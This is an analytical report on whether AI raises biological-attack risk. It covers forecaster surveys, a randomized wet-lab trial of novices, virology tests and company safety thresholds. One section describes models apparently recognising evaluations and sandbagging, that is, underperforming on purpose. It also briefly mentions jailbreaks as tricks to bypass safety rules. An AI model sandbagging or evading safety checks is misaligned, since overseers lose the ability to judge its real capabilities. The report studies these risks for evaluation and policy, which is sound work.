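The largest survey of expert opinion on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

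The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The order is odd, because enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is surely more alarming than a high test score. Medians from 46 people are noisy, and the answers may also be too rough to support fine comparisons between scenarios.

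The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already met the condition about the test by April 2025, when it matched the top team. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a 2026 follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. By then o3 had already matched the virologists on the test, yet the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is already 1.5%. The two surveys had a different mix of participants, so their baselines aren't strictly comparable. But if the test result justified a fivefold rise in risk, we would expect the new baseline to include some of it. The experts in the first survey may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would have many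 other abilities too. The later forecasters may also have been counting on safeguards.

In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make a known virus with AI help, but at only 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their leading models closed and resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Sellers of synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. These estimates suggest that the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% estimate doesn't apply if anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its protections.

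Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a laboratory trial, which had just found that beginners with access to mid-2025 AI models did no better overall than beginners with only the internet. They asked what the forecasters would think if someone repeated the trial with newer models and more of the AI group succeeded. The answers help show whether forecasters expect a jump.

| Success in the AI group | Median yearly risk |
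|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Estimated risk rises in a nearly straight line, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success, both below and above 25% success. The three estimates are opinions, so they show only that forecasters don't expect a threshold in this range.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters also expect a smaller effect than Righetti does. In his model, a 10-percentage-point rise in graduates' success rate, along with the other changes, multiplies the risk by seven. The forecasters expect a 20-point rise to slightly more than double it. Part of the gap arises because their figure includes laboratory accidents and attacks by large groups and states, and help for beginners would hardly affect those.

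### No attacks to check against

These estimates are hard to check against events, because nobody has ever deliberately started an epidemic on the scale they concern. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, as in Righetti's baseline, there would be a 93% chance of going 50 years without one. If it were 1%, as in his AI scenario, the chance would still be 61%. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. The next few years would not help much either, because if the risk rose to 1% tomorrow, there would still be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the following decade.

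Researchers can check some of the inputs, and forecasters have done badly on both checks so far. They expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. They also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 27% of beginners with AI would complete the three main tasks, but 5% did. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. The errors on the two checks are in opposite directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

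Learning the trial's result lowered the forecasters' median estimate of yearly risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the trial, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The estimates were much closer together afterwards, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, and agreement reached that way doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Estimating the relative rise avoids some of the errors in estimating the level of risk, but not errors about who would try to attack. In Righetti's scenario with coaching in laboratory work and planning, the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same with and without AI, so errors in them cancel out of the ratio. His 90% range for the share of people with doctorates in laboratory biology who would try runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. With his other central values unchanged,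 the low end gives a 17-fold rise, from 0.05% to 0.92%, and the high end gives less than a threefold rise, from 1.2% to 3.3%. If many trained biologists already want to attack, AI help for everyone else adds proportionally less. No trial can measure this share, although Righetti suggests that governments may have private information that would narrow the range.

The estimates also aren't independent. Righetti used the institute's 2025 survey as one of his sources, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in that survey. His baselines are similar to those in the surveys partly because both draw on the same opinions.

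Anterola and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold for biological risk. Righetti would accept much of that criticism, but he argues that writing the numbers down at least exposes the assumptions people disagree about, and that companies have to make decisions either way. His model is more useful for exposing those assumptions than for its headline figure. For example, it shows that a better estimate of how many people would try is more valuable than a more precise count of graduates.

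Righetti modeled lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He excludes states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread from person to person, and he suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total risk. His figures therefore leave out well-equipped groups that lack only one skill, and these groups stand to gain the most from AI help.

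## Does AI supply the missing laboratory skill?

In Righetti's model, risk rises in proportion to the share of people who can do the laboratory work, so AI would increase risk if it raised that share. In the largest trial so far, in the summer of 2025, AI had no measurable effect. About 5% of beginners with AI finished the core tasks, against about 7% of beginners with only the internet. But researchers who later reviewed the AI group's notebooks found that on one task, many people had made wrong choices at a computer before they needed any manual skill. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that led to those wrong choices.

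### What the two sides disagree about

Tacit knowledge has several parts, and AI might affect each differently. A model may have learned much of the unwritten know-how, and it can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, but it can't do the physical work.

People who think the barrier is strong stress that skill comes from practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. Olvera's comparison with plumbing and surgery makes this point. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study of Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It describes skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for an untrained person.

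Sceptics also doubt that beginners can use advice well. An expert may notice that a wrong answer makes no sense, but a beginner may follow it for a week and then not know whether the advice or their own execution was at fault.

Brent and McKelvey, of RAND, think safety assessments rely too heavily on missing laboratory skill as a barrier. They claim that experts can put into words what a person needs to know to succeed, and that models available in 2024 could already supply those words.

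Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio put more weight on feedback. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they accept that written instructions alone are unlikely to turn a beginner into an expert, but argue that someone who keeps reporting results to a model and getting corrections could still become good enough to be dangerous. An attacker needs less skill than a virologist because they only have to succeed once.

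The main weakness in Brent and McKelvey's case is that they judged what models wrote, not what beginners managed to do with it. A specialist who checks a model's instructions supplies judgement that a beginner lacks. Their examples of amateurs who succeeded at difficult technical work are also a biased sample, because amateurs who gave up mostly left no record.

Much of this argument treats two questions as one: whether beginners can learn the work without a teacher, and whether AI is what teaches them. If videos and forums already teach most of it, the tacit knowledge barrier is weak, but AI also adds little beyond what the internet provides. Brent and McKelvey could then be right about the barrier and the sceptics right about AI.

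### What a written test can measure

The *Virology Capabilities Test* is the best-known attempt to test tacit knowledge with written questions, and AI overtook virologists on it years before forecasters expected. SecureBio (2026) describes it as 322 questions on practical virology, with a focus on experiments that went wrong. Some questions include images, and the test leaves out overtly hazardous material. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test's designers tried to write questions whose answers could not be found online.

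A question can have several right answers, and the test-taker must select all of them, so scores look low even for people who know the subject well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts averaged 21.1% on the questions that need no image.

Models now score more than twice the experts' 21.1%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists who took the test. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% on the full set and outperformed all of them. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model. The comparison is rough because the experts' score covers only part of the test and experts often answered only a selection of questions, but the gap is too wide for these differences to reverse the result.

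A model that scores 54% gets nearly half the questions wrong. Some of those answers will be mostly right, since missing one correct option is enough to fail a question. A virologist might notice what was missing, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

The test also leaves out much of the difficult work. Before it begins, someone has already noticed that the experiment failed, decided which details matter, described them in the right terms and perhaps taken a clear photograph. It ends when the model answers, so nobody has to carry out the advice. A person in a laboratory has to do all of this, often several times in a row, and may not realise for days that anything is wrong.

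Studies of people working on paper or at a computer have the same limitation, but they show how much has changed. In an early one, whose results RAND published in 2024, teams planned attacks on paper, some with an AI model and some without. According to Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?* (2026), the study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

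Later studies found large effects. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compared non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with non-experts who used only the internet. The AI group's odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

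Beginners can also get expert-level answers from a model when they are given the questions. Scale Labs, a research group at Scale AI, tested this with SecureBio and two universities in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written tests over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds but little biology did longer coding tasks. Those with AI consistently did better than those with only internet search, and on several tests they beat trained experts.

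So beginners can get good answers from chatbots when the question is well framed. Laboratory problems are rarely that well framed, and the trial that had beginners work in a laboratory produced a very different result.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial for which Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

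Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on harmless stand-ins for the stages of making a virus. The organisers gave them no laboratory training except in safety. Participants knew what result to produce but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

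There was a warm-up task, then three core tasks, here called A, B and C, and a follow-up task. Task A calls for careful handling and a trained eye. Task B starts with choices that a person can make at a computer and ends with manual work. Task C yields the harmless final product, and participants could attempt it only after succeeding at Task A. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

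| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Task A | 69% | 55% |
| Task B | 16% | 18% |
| Task C | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would have been.

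In percentage points, a standard calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI between 10 points worse and 7 points better. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed a gain of 10 points among science and engineering graduates in the scenario where risk rises sevenfold. Mid-2025 models probably fell short of that gain, at least for these participants over these eight weeks.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

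More people succeeded at Task A, so it gives a clearer comparison. The AI group was 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, with a range of roughly 0.97 to 1.6 calculated from the counts. It also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made many comparisons, so one significant result is not strong evidence.

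Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), well above the raw figure of 0.79 because the model also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. A small benefit looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely.

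People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the last one of Task B, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. This count overstates the evidence, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

The pattern resembles the one in simulated attacks on a computer network, where the number of steps completed rose long before any run succeeded. But it would look much the same if the last steps stayed hard for years.

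If success at each task had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual shares were 5% and 7%. Part of the difference arises because nobody could attempt Task C without passing Task A, but multiplying only the rates for B and C still gives 3% and 2%. Some people were better at laboratory work in general, which counts against a jump in risk.

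The Task A results challenge both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle because people traditionally learn this kind of work from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. That favours Brent and McKelvey's view that beginners can pick up such skills without a teacher. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, so watching someone do the work may teach it better than reading about it.

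### How far the trial's result carries

The trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants had a working laboratory, a list of materials that included the right ones, and pay for their time, and some tasks were simplified versions of the real work. The trial therefore does not show that 6% of beginners could make a virus, or that Righetti's guess of 1% for graduates is far too low. His figure also allows for people who lose interest, and pay gave the volunteers a reason to continue.

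Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to join them into one project, so the trial says little about end-to-end guidance.

In other respects, the trial may understate what AI can do. A determined person could spend more than eight weeks on the problem and work on it at home, which the rules forbade. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one team member warns that people may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment may be easier to produce than a good description.

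It isn't clear that more practice with AI would have helped. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at Task A. In internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more succeeded more often. More motivated people may ask more questions and also work harder, so this correlation doesn't show that the extra questions helped. The institute's report also doesn't include a success rate for people without a model, which is needed to measure uplift.

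The trial is also already old by AI standards. Companies released four leading models during it, according to METR, and two of them reached the AI group only in the trial's final weeks.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The AI group had good reason to be disappointed on Task B, where Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong details for the computer-based part of the task. AI users asked for their materials sooner than internet users did, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

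The original figures nevertheless made manual skill look like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for Task B, and the researchers counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so 44 had apparently chosen the right materials but failed at the manual work.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the laboratory notebooks and found a problem with that count. Many people had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. When the researchers looked at each person's last attempt, they found that 27 people had used the wrong items and another four had chosen the right items but the wrong method.

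| Task B, AI group | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Reached the manual part with the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Finished | 12 | 12 |
| Went wrong in their choices | 4 | 31 |
| Failed in the manual part | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate in the manual part | 21% | 41% |

The recoding reclassifies most of the failures from bench work to computer work. This changes what a better model could be expected to do, because AI can learn to choose the right items from a list but can't practise bench work on someone's behalf.

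Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the true success rate for the manual part, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. If all 31 people who chose badly would also have failed the manual part, the rate would have been 12 in 60, or 20%. The true figure probably lies between the two.

Even at 41%, manual work remains a serious obstacle. If a perfect adviser had steered all 60 people to the right choices, about 25 would have finished Task B. That would have doubled the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, but about two-thirds of the group would still have failed. Those who succeeded would then have faced Task C, which fewer than one in five people in the AI group completed.

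According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that did the most damage in the trial. They also handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more than any gain in knowledge for beginners, who often don't know what to ask.

A new trial might still find no uplift. A correct answer helps only if the person asks for it, believes it and carries it out, and putting an old question to an AI again doesn't test whether people would do these things. The researchers also chose this part of Task B partly because they expected AI to be able to do it and could easily check the outcome. Improvement on it may not extend to work that depends on watching an experiment over several days.

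The internet group's results are a further reason for caution. Its members had no AI to mislead them, and 18% completed Task B, about the same as in the AI group. Wrong advice may explain why AI failed to help, but it can't explain why most of the internet group failed. They may have made equally bad choices by themselves, in which case a reliable model could help a great deal. If they mostly failed at the manual part, it would help much less. Distinguishing these explanations requires the internet group's notebooks, so recoding the AI group won't settle the question.

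### Can models link the steps themselves?

The choices in Task B involve a small amount of design work. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a longer design task to do by themselves, with online databases and specialist software. By December 2025, models could find the information they needed even from a general description of the goal. They still struggled to produce a complete design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

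By then, models far outscored people with doctorates on individual questions in the same institute's tests. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44%. In mid-2025, models also outscored experts for the first time on questions that included photographs like those a beginner might take. So models could answer nearly any single question well but were still failing to put the answers together.

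This fits the argument that linking the steps could matter more than better answers about each one, but the failure the institute found was entirely digital. Fixing it would remove one obstacle for a beginner but wouldn't help with the manual work.

The December 2025 result is also a poor guide to what models can do now. In its June 2026 tests, SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the model's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. On another design project with several linked tasks, it matched or beat every earlier model on each task it agreed to attempt, though it refused the highest-level planning. These tasks differ from the institute's, so the results don't prove that the old weakness has gone. SecureBio's scientists also still had to supply judgement and perspective that the model lacked,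 which would be harder for a beginner.

### What reported misuse can tell us

Trial volunteers don't intend harm, and there is little public evidence about people who might. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five instances of people using Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Anthropic did not claim that the users intended harm or that an attack was imminent.

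The cases show that people bring this kind of work to a commercial chatbot and that a company can notice at least some of it. They provide almost no evidence about uplift. Measuring uplift would require knowing what the users could already do, whether Claude's answers were right and whether anyone acted on them. Much biology with potential weapons applications is also ordinary medical research, so the users in some or all of the five cases may have had legitimate reasons for asking.

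The five cases also can't serve as a count of would-be attackers. Anthropic sees only its own users and flags only what its monitoring catches, and someone with a serious plan might run a model on a private computer, where no company is watching. Righetti's estimates depend heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. Reports like this could help narrow the estimate of that number if investigators could establish how many flagged users meant harm.

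## How do AI companies decide that a threshold has been crossed?

No company can run a laboratory trial as long as Active Site's before every release, so companies have to use quicker, weaker evidence to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Each company writes a policy threshold in words, chooses tests that seem relevant to that threshold, and judges what the results mean.

Anthropic and OpenAI began applying safeguards when they could no longer show that their models were below the threshold for helping people with basic training. In November 2026, both companies still judged that their models were below the threshold for helping with novel weapons.

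### The wording

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that its approach is still based on it. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a single biological threshold, which Anterola and colleagues quote.

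| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
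| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause severe harm in set scenarios | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and use a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model make a regulated or novel one by itself | Enough to "enable" the expert, or to make people unnecessary |

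A model would not necessarily reach CB-1, High and uplift level 1 at the same time, even though they look similar. CB-1 covers making and using a weapon, while High covers only creating the threat, so a model could reach High well before CB-1. Google DeepMind's uplift level 1 depends on expected harm, and so on how many people would try to misuse the model and how much damage they would do. A model could give beginners real help and stay below that threshold if hardly anyone wanted to misuse it.

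None of these three definitions specifies how much help is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. For the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that range runs from 2,000 people to 20 million. "Significantly help" is just as vague, so two careful evaluators could agree on every number in a trial and still disagree about whether the model had reached CB-1.

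The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI would consider its Critical threshold crossed if a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known but regulated threat without human help. That capability would not meet CB-2, which requires a novel weapon.

Each threshold also has different consequences. At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic responds to CB-1 with a package of protections called ASL-3, including automatic filters on conversations and tighter security for the model. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. Declaring the lower threshold too early is therefore a fairly small burden for a company that already has the safeguards, though it inconveniences legitimate biologists, while declaring Critical too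 early could stop OpenAI's development work.

### Crossing as a precaution

Companies usually announce their decisions in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes how they tested it. The table lists some of the main decisions on biological risk.

| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Treated as over CB-1, provisionally |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High, without definitive evidence |
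| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google DeepMind's uplift level 1 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Still treated as over CB-1; ruling out CB-2 "less clear" |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Treated as High |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Still treated as over CB-1; below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Meets High |

OpenAI's language became firmer over time. The company treated GPT-5 as High even though it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. By November 2026 it had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the threshold, according to the system card quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz notes that Astra did slightly worse on the tests for High, so a leap in its scores does not explain the firmer language.

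Anthropic's language did not become firmer in the same way. In April 2026, eleven months after first applying the stricter protections, it wrote that it was still hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic considered the threshold too loosely specified to judge whether a model had crossed it. More testing cannot fully resolve doubt about what the threshold means.

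There are therefore several possible dates for when AI crossed the lower threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out CB-1. OpenAI was in a similar position with High by August 2025, and within the next fifteen months it became confident enough to drop the qualification. These dates mark changes in what the companies could show, so we can't use them to determine when the risk of an attack rose or whether it rose suddenly.

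In a parallel case from computer security, OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. That dates the company's decision to within hours, but the model's abilities were the same before anyone met to discuss the results.

A precautionary declaration also weakens a company's incentive to find out whether its model has crossed the threshold. Once the company has applied safeguards to one model, it can keep them for the next, as Anthropic did after Opus 4. Establishing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold would have required an expensive trial of a model that Anthropic was about to replace.

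In November 2025, Anthropic was treating its models as over the CB-1 threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it, while Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro against a definition that required added harm on a severe scale. Because the companies used different definitions and standards of proof, they could reach opposite verdicts on two equally capable models. The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro therefore does not necessarily mean that it was less capable than its rivals.

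### Setting a cut-off

A test cut-off is meant to replace a threshold's vague wording with a number. Anthropic's uplift trials show how hard it is to choose a good cut-off.

In a 2025 planning trial, people with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, about half of Anthropic's cut-off of 5 times. No model could have reached that cut-off in this trial. The internet group scored 25% and the maximum score was 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 4.

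The same result looks different in percentage points. A ratio of 2.53 means the AI group scored about 63%, so Claude provided about half of the possible improvement. If the internet group had scored 10% and the AI group still 63%, the ratio would have been 6.3, well above the cut-off. A ratio can therefore cross a cut-off because of a different control group or a harder or easier task, even when the model is the same.

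Another series of trials used expert participants and a preset cut-off of 2. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Although the ratio had moved closer to the cut-off, graders found the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors.

These trials were small, and the published ratios came without confidence intervals, which could be wide. Suppose a hypothetical trial has ten people in each group, the internet group averages 30%, the AI group averages 59%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 12 points. The ratio would be 1.97, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.6.

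With that much noise, evaluators would have to measure a ratio of about 1.6 or less to be 95% confident that the true value was below 2, and about 2.5 or more to be equally confident that it was above 2. Both of Anthropic's results fall between those figures, so neither shows with that confidence which side of 2 the true value is on. With forty people in each group, the uncertain range would shrink to between about 1.8 and 2.2, which would still include both results.

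A company can therefore go through several generations of models without being able to show either that a model has reached a threshold or that it hasn't. If capability rises slowly, this uncertainty may last a year or more. Larger trials would shorten that period, but they would cost more and take longer, and the supply of suitable experts is limited.

### What the tests miss

Written tests are cheaper to repeat, but many no longer distinguish one model from the next. OpenAI has acknowledged that models score near the top of its long written questions on planning an attack. Such scores can show that a model has one of the abilities an attacker would need, but not whether the latest model is slightly better than the last one or far better.

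Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. In the simulated attacks on a company network, success rose steadily with the token budget (tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), by up to 59% when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million. The researchers who ran the tests saw no sign of levelling off, according to Anterola and colleagues. A cut-off is therefore incomplete without a token budget, because a model that fails with a small budget may pass with a larger one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million tokens for one automated biological design task, and nobody has published how its score would change with more.

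Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then perform below their real ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could explain the dip at Opus 4.6, though noise in a small trial could explain it just as well. Mowshowitz has the same worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and did slightly worse in biology. In its framework, OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by using testing methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

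Small testing budgets and sandbagging both make a model look safer than it is. Written tests make it look more dangerous, because writing a good plan is much easier than building a weapon. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so a score just under a cut-off is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic has gradually stopped relying on cut-offs. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it specified its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced that rule with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. By 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not say in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold.

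This is a sensible response to tests that go out of date within months. The fivefold cut-off shows the risk of committing to a number before knowing how the control group will perform. But outsiders can check a number more easily than an argument, and a company that decides after seeing the results has more freedom to reach the conclusion it prefers.

Companies once tried to deal with uncertainty by leaving a margin between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for this purpose. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

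Smooth progress in a model's abilities would only partly reassure people who expect a jump in risk, because the chance of completing an attack could still rise suddenly.

The companies also do most of the judging. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's periodic risk reports. The trust had not used that power for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog.

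### The rewriting of CB-2

In May 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2. The old definition covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

A month earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had written that this definition, read very literally, applied to Opus 4.7 and "many models already", because they gave such teams significant help. It said that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic later described the revision as an attempt "to better track the threat model of concern".

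Under the new definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model for the whole process, from designing a weapon to using it, without recruiting the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have needed. In footnotes, Anthropic says such a team might, for example, have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top international programmes, and that there might be only hundreds of suitable specialists in the world. What the team would otherwise have needed is judged against a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023.

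The change made the threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. The harm now has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, whereas before it had to be far worse. But the model's help now has to be enough to replace a specialist, where before it only had to be "significant", and this matters more for current models. Many models had crossed the old threshold if it is taken literally, but Anthropic's assessment is that none has crossed the new one.

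The new wording resembles the argument for a jump in risk. It describes a team that has everything except one scarce kind of expertise, and a model crosses the threshold if it supplies that expertise. If that expertise is the only remaining barrier, the policy threshold and the capability threshold should roughly coincide, which was not true of a threshold defined by "significant help".

The definition could miss a model that makes a team moderately better at several stages without replacing any specialist. Because gains at different stages multiply, such a model might increase risk a great deal. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He calls the replacement of scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look only at that one.

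He also objects to companies changing thresholds as their models approach them. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, because a commitment means little if a company keeps it only when it agrees with the result. He accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient, but wants companies to have much stronger reasons for changing them, especially when a decision is pending.

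Anthropic had a fair reason to revise CB-2, because a threshold that many existing models already meet gives no warning about the next model, and treating them all as CB-2 would have made the category useless. The timing is easier to criticize. Anthropic could have discovered how broad the wording was before a model met it. Because the revision came a month after the problem appeared, readers can't easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or acting for convenience. Strangely, Anthropic left CB-1 unchanged, even though it had said in the same system card that CB-1 was hard to apply.

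### The Mythos verdicts

Claude Mythos is Anthropic's most capable series of models. In April 2026 the first of them, Mythos Preview, beat three-quarters of the human participants in a biological design test. Anthropic regards success on that test as an early sign of the CB-2 threshold, necessary but not sufficient for crossing it. In a separate exercise, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

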